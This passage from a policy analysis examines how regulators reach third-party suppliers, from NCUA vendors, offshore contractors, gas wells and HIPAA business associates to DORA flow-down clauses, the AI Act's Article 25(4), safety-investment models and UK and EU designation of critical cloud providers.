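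The agency's case would be stronger if it could show that examined suppliers fail less often than others, but its paper doesn't make that comparison. When Representative Bill Foster introduced a new bill in 2026 to restore the power, Anthony Hernandez, president of the Defense Credit Union Council, wanted Congress first to identify the specific gap and explain why existing powers could not fill it, according to FedScoop. Foster argues that AI makes cyberattacks more sophisticated and suppliers a more dangerous weak point. His bill would also give a similar power to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the big mortgage finance companies.

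NCUA no longer leads the campaign. John Crews replaced Hauptman in August 2026 and is the only member of its three-seat board, according to the National Law Review's *Crews Sworn in as Member of NCUA Board; Designated Chairman*. Before his confirmation, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him whether the agency should be able to examine suppliers. He answered in writing that he would monitor for gaps in its authority, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Dr. Christopher Phelan, Mr. John Crews, and Mr. Jeffrey Ledbetter* (2026). For now, NCUA and the bank regulators are working on joint guidance about suppliers, and Newsroom America reports that they are taking comments on the draft until 16 December 2026. Such guidance covers how credit unions should check their suppliers but gives NCUA no power over them.

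### Offshore contractors and the meaning of "You"

An oil company that drills in federal waters holds a lease from the government, but contractors do much of the work. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had done the cementing. The government wanted to hold accountable every company whose mistakes could cause such an accident.

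For about 60 years, the government enforced its safety rules under the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953 only against leaseholders, permit holders and the operators they appointed. If a contractor broke a rule, the government held the operator responsible. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which the Interior Department created after the Deepwater Horizon spill, changed this without a new statute. It first cited a contractor directly in 2011, and its *Issuance of an Incident of Non Compliance (INC) to Contractors* (August 2012) set out when inspectors should do so.

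Drilling contractors objected within days. According to Maritime Professional's *Drilling Contractors Might Quit US Gulf Work* (2012), their trade association argued that countries around the world hold the operator ultimately responsible for accidents at a well, and pointed out that rigs were in demand elsewhere. Having a single company in charge has some merit, because if several companies share a duty, each may assume that another has done the inspection. Contractors had also set their prices and bought insurance on the understanding that they would follow the operator's instructions and the operator would deal with the regulator.

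In the first of two cases that tested the new policy, BSEE cited Island Operating, which supplied workers to the leaseholder Apache, over an incident in June 2012. A federal court in Louisiana ruled for the company in December 2016. A summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, *District Court Rules That BSEE Has No Statutory Authority to Enforce OCSLA* (2017), explains the reasoning. The Act allows penalties against "any person" who breaks the rules, but it places the safety duties on "any holder of a lease or permit". The judge held that only someone with a duty can be penalised for neglecting it, and that BSEE could not create the missing duty by regulation. But he refused to order the agency to stop citing contractors altogether.

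Congress had left the opposite gap in workplace safety law, which required the longshoremen at Camden to wear hard hats but set no penalty for them if they refused. The offshore Act had a penalty that seemed to cover contractors but, on this reading, gave them no duty.

The other case began in November 2012, when an explosion killed three people on a platform belonging to Black Elk Energy. Workers had been replacing pipes, some of them within 20 feet of an oil tank. The government alleged that the contractors had not inspected the area, made the pipes safe or obtained proper permission to weld, and it brought criminal charges against Black Elk and several contractors. In *United States of America v. Don Moss* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the charges that relied on the offshore safety rules.

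They did so on narrower grounds than the court in *Island Operating*. The welding rules were addressed to "You", a style the Interior Department had adopted in 1999 to make its regulations easier to read. The regulations defined "You" as the leaseholder, the operator and a few similar parties, but not contractors. The department had rejected a proposal for a broader definition that would have covered them.

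The government relied on another rule, which made the leaseholder, the operator and "the person actually performing the activity" jointly responsible for compliance. The argument was reasonable, since the department had written when proposing the rule in 1998 that everyone working for an operator must also comply. But in the same passage, the department explained that the agency would hold the operator accountable for its contractors. The judges concluded that the rule was meant to stop operators from escaping responsibility by hiring somebody else.

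BSEE's own earlier statements hurt it the most. In 2010 it wrote that it did not regulate contractors. At a public workshop on new safety rules after the spill, it told oil companies in bold capitals that the definition of "You" "DOES NOT include a CONTRACTOR". The judges thought it unfair to prosecute people under a new reading of rules that the agency had applied differently for decades.

The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the Act itself would allow BSEE to regulate contractors. In December 2017 BSEE dropped its appeal in the Island Operating case. The law firm Baker Donelson noted that the agency could still try to rewrite its regulations to name contractors, which would force the courts to decide whether the Act allows this. BSEE would probably have a harder time in court now, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

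BSEE went back to penalising operators. Its *Civil Penalties Program* (2025) lists $883,568 that Byron Energy paid in the 2024 fiscal year's penalties for an improperly maintained brake on a jack-up rig, a kind of rig that usually belongs to a drilling contractor.

The defeat did limited harm because the government could still punish operators and contractors under other laws. Black Elk admitted that its agents and employees had broken the welding rules, and the contractors still faced charges of manslaughter or water pollution, according to the Justice Department's *Black Elk Energy Offshore Operations LLC Convicted*. Transocean had already agreed in 2013 to pay $1.4 billion in penalties under the Clean Water Act, according to POGO's *Ruling Limits Government's Power to Police Offshore Drilling*. But those laws apply mostly after oil has reached the water or somebody has died, and BSEE had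 wanted to cite a contractor for a missed inspection before an explosion.

### Gas wells and the power grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) enforces reliability standards on the operators of the American power grid and the owners of power plants. In a cold spell the grid needs its gas-fired plants, most of which burn gas as it arrives by pipeline and store little or none. But federal law has left the regulation of gas production to the states since 1938, so FERC cannot order the owner of a well to protect it from freezing.

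After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas in February 2011, FERC and NERC, the body that writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated jointly and recommended that state officials consider minimum winter standards for gas production. Texas did not adopt any. In February 2021 a much worse storm left more than 4.5 million people in the state without power, some for days, and officials attributed 246 deaths to it.

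A second joint inquiry found that frozen equipment caused about 44% of the power plants' outages and other failures. Fuel problems caused about 31%, mostly because gas did not arrive. In December 2022 another storm forced grid operators in the southeastern United States to cut off power to customers. In that storm, freezing caused 31% of the plant failures, fuel problems about 24%, and mechanical and electrical faults about 41%.

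Gas suppliers therefore mattered a great deal, but most of the failures in both storms began at power plants, which FERC could regulate.

The gas companies also had reasonable arguments. Many power plants buy gas on interruptible terms, which are cheaper because the pipeline can serve other customers first when supplies run short. A plant that saves money this way cannot fairly complain that the gas industry refused to supply it. Some Texas gas sites shut down in 2021 because the blackouts cut off their electricity, and nobody had put them on the list of sites to protect. Winter equipment costs money at every well, including old wells that produce very little, and mainly benefits electricity users.

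FERC did what it could through the companies it regulates. It approved standards that require power plants to prepare for cold weather and to tell grid operators about limits on their fuel supply. These warnings let an operator arrange for another plant if one may run short of gas, but they don't increase the gas supply. FERC and NERC also asked an industry standards body to bring gas and power companies together, and after the 2022 storm they called for legislation to set winter reliability rules for the gas system. Congress had not passed any by the end of 2025.

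In June 2021, Texas passed a law requiring weather protection at gas facilities that supply power plants, and the state's oil and gas regulator adopted the detailed rules in August 2022. The law gave FERC no new power, but the state regulator now had authority over the wells that mattered most to the Texas grid. The law did not cover wells in other states, and the 2022 storm sharply cut production in the Appalachian gas fields of the northeastern United States.

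### Companies that handle health records

The health case is the only one in which Congress gave the agency the authority it lacked. HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, applied to hospitals, doctors and health insurers, which hired other companies to send bills, store files and analyse records. When the Department of Health and Human Services issued its privacy rule in December 2000, it acknowledged that it had no statutory authority over those companies, which the rule calls business associates.

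The department relied instead on the business associate agreements that hospitals must sign with their contractors. A contractor that lost patients' records had broken its contract with the hospital but not federal privacy law. The hospital could cancel the contract or sue. The department could generally act against the hospital only if the hospital had known of a pattern of breaches and done nothing.

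Congress changed this in February 2009 as part of its economic stimulus package. The package spent billions of dollars helping doctors and hospitals adopt electronic records, which would put far more patient information in the hands of technology companies, and it made contractors directly liable for protecting the records. The department completed its rule in January 2013, and contractors had to comply by that September. The rule also covers subcontractors, however far down the chain they are, so a hospital's billing company and the firm that stores the billing company's files both answer to the department.

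In 2016 the department applied the rule to cloud hosts, explaining that a host that stores patients' records is a business associate even if the records are encrypted and the host does not have the key. It also stated that a business associate may not cut off a hospital's access to its patients' records, for example during a payment dispute. This comes close to directly banning a practical veto. Before 2013 the hospital would have had to rely on its contract to prevent this.

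The contracts remain compulsory, which is why the Bedrock customer with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign one. Direct liability also lets a regulator enforce much of what the contracts require. In 2016 the department reached its first settlement with a business associate, a Catholic organisation in Philadelphia that provided services to nursing homes. The organisation paid $650,000 after the theft of a phone that held the records of 412 residents.

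Change Healthcare, a medical payments processor, was subject to these rules but still suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024 that exposed the data of about 190 million people and disrupted payments across the country. The rules also cover only the privacy and security of health information, so the department could not use them to make a supplier of medical AI let a hospital test its system for bias.

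### What the four cases can tell a regulator

| Third party | When the gap became clear | What prompted action | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit unions' suppliers | December 2001, when NCUA's power lapsed | Nothing has yet been enough | None, though a bill is before the House | 25 years so far |
| Offshore contractors | 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion | The explosion itself | None; courts rejected the agency's attempt and operators still pay | 16 years so far |
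| Gas suppliers | 2011, after a freeze in Texas | The storm of February 2021 | Texas law in 2021 and rules in 2022; no federal law by the end of 2025 | 10 years in Texas |
| Companies handling health records | December 2000, when the department issued its privacy rule | Federal spending on electronic records | Statute in 2009, rule in 2013 | 8 years to the statute, nearly 13 until companies had to comply |

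The four cases are well documented because the gaps caused trouble for years. If a legislature had closed a similar gap within months, auditors and courts would have had little to write about. The delays in the table are therefore not typical, and readers can't use them to estimate how long an AI regulator would wait.

The cases also do not establish that disasters bring new powers. The 2021 storm led to a law in Texas, and two rail crashes led Congress to require cameras in passenger trains. But after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill, Congress did not extend the offshore Act's safety duties to contractors. The health statute did not follow a disaster, and its supporters attached it to a large spending bill that was going to pass anyway. NCUA got its original power because of a deadline that nobody could postpone. Four cases are too few to separate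 the effect of a crisis from that of a convenient bill or a well-organised industry.

These cases are better evidence of what can go wrong. NCUA's experience shows that suppliers do not always cooperate voluntarily and that Congress does not always act when many experts recommend it. The offshore cases show the risk of stretching existing rules to cover a new party. BSEE lost partly because of its own earlier statements, so an AI regulator that expects to need power over cloud hosts should be careful about announcing that its rules do not apply to them.

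The cases also differ in whether the third party refused to cooperate. NCUA's suppliers turned examiners away and rejected their advice. The offshore contractors had agreed to do the work and allegedly did it badly, and many gas suppliers could not deliver because their equipment had frozen. A power to inspect would have helped NCUA, but keeping gas wells from freezing requires insulation and someone to pay for it.

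Working through the regulated company also suited some cases better than others. An oil company can dismiss a contractor that skips inspections, and it knows it will pay the penalty if it keeps the contractor on. A power plant can buy a firm gas contract in the summer, but it has little bargaining power once the pipes have frozen. A small credit union relies on its core system every day and can replace it only slowly and at great expense, so the supplier has much less reason to fear losing the credit union's business.

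## Binding the third party through the regulated firm

An agency that cannot give orders to a supplier can often give them to the supplier's customer. The usual tool is the flow-down clause, a term that the legislature requires the regulated party to obtain from its suppliers. A supplier signs because it wants the business, and signing makes it a party to the contract, so the rule that contracts cannot bind outsiders does not apply. American hospitals used such clauses to bind the companies that handled their records, and in 2013 those companies also began to answer directly to the health department.

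In the warehouse example, a law could forbid the company from using any cloud host that does not promise to keep the agent's logs for six months. The host could still refuse, but it would lose this customer and, if it kept refusing, every other customer the law covered.

### What European banks must obtain from their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a firm that buys computing services remains "fully responsible" for its legal duties at all times. A bank therefore has no excuse like the one in Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control.

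Article 30 of DORA requires every contract for computing services to state where the supplier will process the data and how the bank will get its data back if the supplier goes bankrupt. The supplier must also promise to cooperate fully with the bank's regulators, and to help when something goes wrong with the service, either free or at a price set in advance.

For services that support critical or important functions, the list is longer. The supplier must test its plans for keeping the service running and take part in exercises in which testers attack the bank's systems. If the bank leaves, the supplier must keep serving it long enough for it to move. The supplier must also give the bank and its regulator unrestricted rights to enter, inspect and audit.

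NCUA has lacked such a right over credit unions' suppliers for most of the time since 2001. The European right is weaker in one respect, because it comes from a contract that the regulator has not signed. If a supplier turned an inspector away, the regulator's surest remedy would be against the bank. National contract law would probably determine whether the regulator could sue the supplier.

Cloud hosts can fairly object to unlimited inspections, because many customers share a large data centre and an inspector acting for one of them might see or disturb what belongs to the others. DORA therefore lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights.

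A bank that cannot afford to leave its supplier will struggle to hold it to these promises, so DORA also makes banks prepare to leave. Before signing, a bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. For critical services it needs a tested exit plan and a list of alternatives. The contract must let it terminate in several situations, including one where the arrangement stops the regulator from supervising the bank effectively. Each firm also keeps a register of its computing contracts, which the regulator can ask to see. (A few suppliers that the EU has designated as critical answer to EU supervisors directly as well.)

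### Article 25(4) of the AI Act

The AI Act has a much shorter provision, Article 25(4), which activeMind.legal reproduces. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, roughly the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies something used in the system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that this covers suppliers of tools, services, processes and components, including AI models.

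DORA sets out what banks must obtain, whereas Article 25(4) applies to the supplier as well as the provider. This may make little difference in practice, because the Act's main list of fines for businesses, as the EU adopted it in 2024, names the articles on providers, importers, distributors and deployers, but not Article 25. If a supplier withholds information, the provider risks a fine for its own breach, while the supplier may risk only losing a customer unless national law adds a penalty. The provision also sets no minimum terms, gives the regulator no right to inspect the supplier, and leaves the price to the parties. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, may recommend voluntary model contract terms.

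Suppliers who publish their work under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the work is a general-purpose AI model, as CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) points out. If a company builds a high-risk system from a free logging program maintained by volunteers and a language model whose weights anyone can download, the volunteers are exempt but the model's developer is not, although both may be unaware of the company. Exempting the volunteers seems reasonable, because they earn nothing from the company and a duty to negotiate with every user might make them stop publishing. The developer could perhaps publish standard terms alongside the weights to serve as the written agreement, but it is unclear whether that would be enough.

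Article 25(4) would do little about the three refusals in the warehouse example, because it helps only providers and the warehouse company is a deployer. The company that built the agent could rely on it against its own cloud host, but not against the staff representatives or the retailer, who supply nothing to the system. The maker of brain-scan software also could not use it against a hospital that uses the software but will not release diagnoses, because the hospital is a customer and not a supplier.

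A deployer can, however, become a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the warehouse company used a general office assistant to evaluate workers, it would probably take on all of a provider's duties and could then ask its suppliers for written agreements. The original provider would no longer have those duties but would have to cooperate and supply the necessary information.

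The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. The warehouse agent falls under the earlier date because, according to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. Software in a medical device falls under the later one. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

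Companies still have a reason to act now. A three-year contract signed in December 2026 will run past both dates, and a supplier has less reason to accept new terms once the customer depends on it.

### What a supplier's cooperation is worth

How much a flow-down clause can achieve depends on what the regulated party would do if the supplier refused. The following model is only an illustration, with invented figures in thousands of euros. The warehouse company needs its host to keep logs, and it has four options:

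- It can pay the host, which will want at least its own cost, c.
- It can switch to a host that will keep the logs, at a total cost of S.
- It can withdraw the agent and lose V, the profit the agent would have earned.
- It can run the agent without logs. If the regulator catches it with probability q and fines it F, this costs qF on average.

The company takes the cheapest option. It will therefore pay the host no more than the least of S, V and qF, and it can buy the host's cooperation only if

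c ≤ min(S, V, qF).

The host can charge any price between c and that limit. Now let S = 30, V = 20 and q = 0.1.

| Fine (F) | Expected penalty (qF) | Most the company will pay | Host's cost (c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Company buys the logs for between 2 and 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 8 | Company runs the agent without logs |
| 250 | 25 | 20 | 8 | Company buys the logs for between 8 and 20 |
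| 250 | 25 | 20 | 25 | Company withdraws the agent |

Raising the fine gets the logs from the host whose cost is 8. Raising it above 200 achieves nothing more, because the expected penalty then exceeds the 20 that the company would lose by withdrawing. The larger fine also lets a host whose cost is 2 charge up to 20 instead of 5 for logs it would have kept anyway, so the company pays more with no gain in safety.

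Making switching easier has neither drawback. If S fell to 15, the company facing the host with a cost of 25 would move to another host and keep both the agent and the logs. The host with a cost of 8 could charge at most 15. This is a good argument for DORA's exit plans and for the EU Data Act's rules requiring cloud providers to help departing customers.

The model also explains why DORA requires a bank to agree in advance what a supplier will charge for help with an incident. During an outage, a bank cannot switch quickly and is losing money every hour, so S and V are both very large. A supplier that set its price then could charge almost anything.

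Suppliers may also try to charge for accepting the contract terms. The website of ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, lists a question to the EU's financial supervisors about whether a supplier may charge a financial firm "merely for signing" a DORA addendum. The question is marked as rejected, with no answer. One question cannot show how common such charges are, but under the model, a supplier whose customers cannot easily leave would probably try to impose them.

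### Small customers, unions and hidden breaches

The model assumes the host will bargain, but a very large host may not. Negotiating special terms with a small customer can cost more than the customer is worth, so the host offers everyone the same contract. As with the credit unions that shared one small supplier, no single customer can make an expensive change worthwhile for the host, though many customers asking together might.

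A flow-down law can make a host's customers ask for the same clause together. Each customer can truthfully tell the host that it may not sign without the clause, and the host has to write the clause only once. But this works only if the customers under the law matter to the host. A global cloud company might give up a few dozen warehouse customers rather than change a service it sells to everybody else.

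As an exception, DORA lets a microenterprise, which has fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, agree to leave inspections to an independent third party that the supplier appoints. The supplier pays less for inspections but chooses its own inspector. This is probably better than a right of inspection that a firm with eight employees could not afford to use.

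Long supply chains weaken the tool further. A DORA contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical function, and on what conditions. Banks must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent them or their regulator from monitoring the work. But each company in the chain can enforce only its own contracts, so a bank relies on its supplier to supervise the next company along.

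Unions fit the model badly because they often want something other than money. The longshoremen at Camden found the hard hats uncomfortable, and UPS drivers objected to managers watching them. Some workers would accept a measure in exchange for higher pay, but the Teamsters' contract with UPS instead changed the measure, keeping the alarm and removing the footage. UPS could offer that only because no law required the footage. If a law specifies every detail of a safety measure, the employer can offer only pay. A large fine may even strengthen the union's position, since the employer then loses more if the union refuses the measure.

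Customers pose a different problem because they pay the regulated firm. In the warehouse example, the warehouse company may prefer an expected penalty of 5 to asking the retailer, its best client, for an unpopular clause.

The tool also depends on the regulator detecting breaches. If the chance of detection is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, a fine of 250 has an expected cost of only 2.5, and the fine would have to reach 2,000 to match the 20 that the company would lose by withdrawing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why detection may be unlikely for AI that a company uses only internally. A product on the market attracts user complaints, tests by researchers and press coverage, but an internal system does not.

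Kwon and Casper reviewed EU and US rules, adopted or proposed in 2025, for the most advanced AI systems. California's and New York's laws require summaries of the risks from internal use, but neither provides an independent way to verify them. A proposed federal law would let regulators demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. These rules concern AI developers, so they are only indirect evidence about companies like the warehouse operator, though an agent that assigns shifts inside a warehouse is at least as hard to observe as a developer's internal use of AI.

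Flow-down clauses make one kind of breach easier to detect, because a regulator can ask for a bank's register, read the contracts and see whether a clause is missing. With q at 0.5, even the smaller fine of 50 has an expected cost of 25, as much as the fine of 250 had before. But the contract will not show whether the host keeps the logs. The host saves money by not keeping them, and the customer may not look at them until there is an accident. A customer that does find out may say nothing, because reporting the host would also reveal its own breach.

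### How a duty on one firm changes another's effort

Besides refusing to cooperate, a supplier may do less than before if it knows that the law makes its customer responsible for the result. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of two firms. A developer builds a general AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

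In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each firm pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Suppose that the firms split the revenue equally. The specialist then earns 0.5 for each additional unit, and it stops adding safety at 0.25, where the next bit would cost more than it earned. The developer does the same, so the product reaches 0.5 and each firm makes

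0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist, and nobody else, to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.49, a level the firms already exceed. The developer can then contribute nothing, because the specialist will supply the whole 0.49. The specialist still makes a small profit by doing so (0.245 in revenue against about 0.240 in costs) and would make nothing if it withdrew. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

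This calculation keeps the equal split. In their own worked example, Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate the split once both firms know the rule. The developer then gets about 88% of the revenue and invests slightly less than before, and the specialist's profit falls to zero. Safety again ends at 0.49.

A fall of 0.01 hardly matters, but the fall can be larger. With an equal split, the same formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes it worthwhile for the developer to contribute nothing, which leaves the product exactly at the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore cut safety by about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing, and one above 0.5 could not make the product less safe than it would be without the rule.

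In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers may relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will catch what they miss.

The model gives a more hopeful result when the regulator sets a minimum for both firms. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm makes 0.25, more than it made without any rule. The firms could not have reached this by an informal promise, because each would be tempted to do less. Once the developer had invested 0.5, for example, the specialist would have done best to stop at 0.75, leaving the developer with only 0.125.

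A law that works through flow-down clauses falls between these two cases. It places the duty on the downstream firm, as in the version that backfires, but the clauses can also require action from the supplier. DORA's clauses, for example, require the supplier to test its continuity plans. Article 25(4) of the AI Act mostly covers information and assistance, so a supplier could hand over every document its customer needed and still cut back its own testing. The danger is smaller with general-purpose models, because their developers have some duties of their own under the Act.

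In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no backfiring. Tsoy's analysis has one AI provider serving several competing firms. Accidents cost those firms money, and the provider benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model. A minimum standard for the firms never reduces anyone's investment. A minimum for the provider can lead the firms to invest less, because the provider has already done part of the work, but it never lowers combined safety investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's cost assumptions and to its omission of competition among the firms and details of how they bargain.

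Much of the disagreement seems to come from how each model assumes the downstream firm responds when its supplier cuts back. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated specialist adds the same 0.25 to safety whatever the developer has done. A developer that did less would have a less safe product and earn less revenue, so it keeps working on safety until a rule forces the specialist to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, firms always top up to a target level of safety, so a weak rule gives the provider no new reason to cut back. A bank with a large risk department may behave like Tsoy's firms, but a small warehouse operator that takes whatever the developer sells probably does not. Neither paper tests its model on data from actual companies.

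Tsoy's model assumes perfect enforcement, an assumption that fails when breaches are hard to see, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, very strict rules can still drive the provider out of the market or make the firms give up AI, much as the warehouse company withdraws its agent when cooperation costs 25.

Without regulation, the provider may also invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. An improvement to its model benefits every customer, but the provider negotiates its fee with each of them separately and never recovers the full value. The customers would gain by sharing the cost of the improvement, as a host's small customers would by sharing the cost of a new logging system, but they do not do so under separate contracts. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover part of the money by taxing the companies involved.

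## Supervising the third party directly

A contract clause binds a cloud host only to its customers, and a small customer may be unable to enforce it or unwilling to report a breach. A legislature can avoid this by having an agency supervise the host directly. Such supervision usually covers only designated companies, because supervising every supplier would overwhelm the agency with companies that hardly matter. Financial regulators in the EU and the United Kingdom now supervise some of the largest cloud companies this way, but only to keep banks and insurers running.

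### How the United Kingdom designates a supplier

A 2023 statute gave British financial regulators powers over "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could shake the financial system. The regulators are the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank and supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets. Their rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bound nobody until the Treasury named a supplier. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes the procedure:

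1. One of the regulators will usually recommend a supplier. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation.
2. If the Treasury sees merit in the case, it writes to the supplier, which has three months to respond in writing or in meetings.
3. The Treasury decides within another three months. The test is whether disruption to the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.
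4. The Treasury tells the supplier which of its services are "material", because more detailed rules apply to those.
5. The Treasury names the supplier in regulations, and the regulators' rules apply from the day these take effect.

The test for designation concerns how much others depend on the supplier, which need not have done anything wrong. HSF Kramer (2026) quotes a Treasury letter to Parliament which says that designation implies no judgement on the quality, security or reliability of a supplier's services. This makes the decision easier to defend, because an agency that had to prove misconduct first might spend years arguing about it, as BSEE did with offshore contractors.

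The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists one subsidiary each of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury designates single companies, so it had to identify the company in each group that mattered most to British finance. Only Oracle's is a UK company, and the others are the Luxembourg and Irish subsidiaries through which the American groups sell in Europe. A regulator can therefore reach a foreign supplier without power over its parent.

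A designated supplier must follow rules on governance, cyber resilience, its own supply chain, changes to its systems, and the handling and reporting of incidents. It also has six general duties, including being open and cooperative with the regulators. The regulators can gather information and assess how well its services would withstand disruption. If it breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly, attach conditions to its services or forbid it to serve financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), which does not list fines.

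Banks keep all their own duties, including checking their suppliers and planning for outages, so both the supplier and the bank are answerable. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a rule that bound only the downstream firm could make the supplier do less, while a minimum standard for both firms made the product safer.

### How the EU regime differs

In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under DORA. Article 31 requires the authorities to consider how far a supplier's failure would affect financial stability, how important the firms that rely on it are, whether those firms use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. A supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide. One of the three then becomes its lead overseer.

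| | EU | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The three supervisory authorities together | The Treasury, usually after a regulator's recommendation |
| Who is eligible | Suppliers of computing and communications services | Any supplier, technical or not |
| Designated so far | 19 | 4 |
| What the supervisor can obtain | Information, inspections, and reports on how the supplier has responded to advice | Information and resilience assessments |
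| How it can demand changes | Recommendations | Binding rules |
| Strongest sanctions | Daily penalties; national regulators can make financial firms stop using the supplier | Conditions on services; a ban on serving financial firms |
| Responsibility of banks and insurers | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The EU overseer has strong powers to find things out and weaker powers to change them. Under Article 35 of DORA, a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The most it could pay is therefore 1% of half a year's turnover:

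0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% of a year's turnover.

For a supplier with a turnover of €50 billion, the penalty is €250 million. But it does not apply to a supplier that lets the inspectors in, reads their recommendations and explains why it will not follow them. As a last resort, national regulators can then order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This again works through the regulated firm.

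The most severe sanction in each regime is also the hardest to use. If the UK regulators barred Amazon from serving banks, they would cause the disruption they designated Amazon to prevent. A supplier that knows this has less reason to fear a ban, so conditions and public criticism probably matter more in practice. Nobody can yet say how the UK regulators will use these powers. They promise to be "proportionate", which Morrison Foerster finds unclear.

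### What the finance regimes could do for an AI safety measure

Neither regime can help the warehouse company, because it is not a financial firm. Suppose instead that a bank uses an AI agent to approve payments and wants the host to log the agent's actions. If the host refuses, its service still works. The FCA's notice limits the regulators' oversight to "the resilience of the services" that designated companies provide to UK financial firms, and a missing log does not make those services less resilient. The refusal would also have to concern a service the regulators treat as systemic, and a new AI service may not qualify even if the same host's ordinary storage does.

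There is some overlap with AI safety, however. A host's duty to guard against cyberattacks covers the machines that run banks' AI models, so the regulators could press it to protect the models' weights. They could also ask what it records about AI services, and it would have to answer openly. If an AI agent caused an outage, the host would have to report it.

The logs might qualify as a security measure. Anthropic wanted them partly to detect stolen accounts, and DORA lets the overseer recommend security requirements for services to financial firms. The overseer could reasonably say that a host is not secure if it cannot detect a thief using a bank's account. But it could only recommend the logs, not require them, and only for services that financial firms use. It would have a much weaker case for recommending a log that showed whether the agent treated borrowers fairly.

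A resilience supervisor might even make it harder to shut down a dangerous model quickly. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, any bank that had built a service on them lost it with almost no warning. The supervisor's job is to keep banks running, so it will want long notice before a model is withdrawn, whereas someone trying to stop a dangerous model wants to switch it off at once. Both aims can be met if the bank has a substitute ready, such as an older model, and the supervisor could usefully require one.

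In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury chose the four largest cloud providers to the financial sector and did not designate any company for developing AI models. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the decision but said "there may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury expects to designate more suppliers but intends to keep the number small. From March 2027, financial firms will have to report their important supplier arrangements, which should show regulators how many of them depend on the same AI company.

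Even then, the test would be whether an AI company's failure could endanger the financial system. An agency that wanted hosts to support logging, testing or human oversight in warehouses and hospitals would need a statute with a different test, such as whether many companies need the host to meet their AI safety duties.

The legislature could also choose different sanctions, such as fines. A UK government policy paper describes another kind of designation, under which regulators could inspect suppliers and fine those that fall short of cyber security requirements. A supplier could appeal to a tribunal, which would decide whether the designation should stand. A fine is easier to use than a ban because the supplier's customers keep their service.

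### Four roles for compute providers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a wider role for compute providers, the companies that own data centres and rent out computing power. They argue that regulators rely heavily on what AI developers report about themselves and have few means of checking it. Compute providers are well placed to check those reports because developers of the most advanced models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, often in a provider's data centre.

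| Role | What the host would do | Whether it was feasible in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and attack | Yes against opportunists, no against well-funded experts |
| Record keeper | Keep data on who its customers are and how much computing they use | Yes, and hosts already collect much of it |
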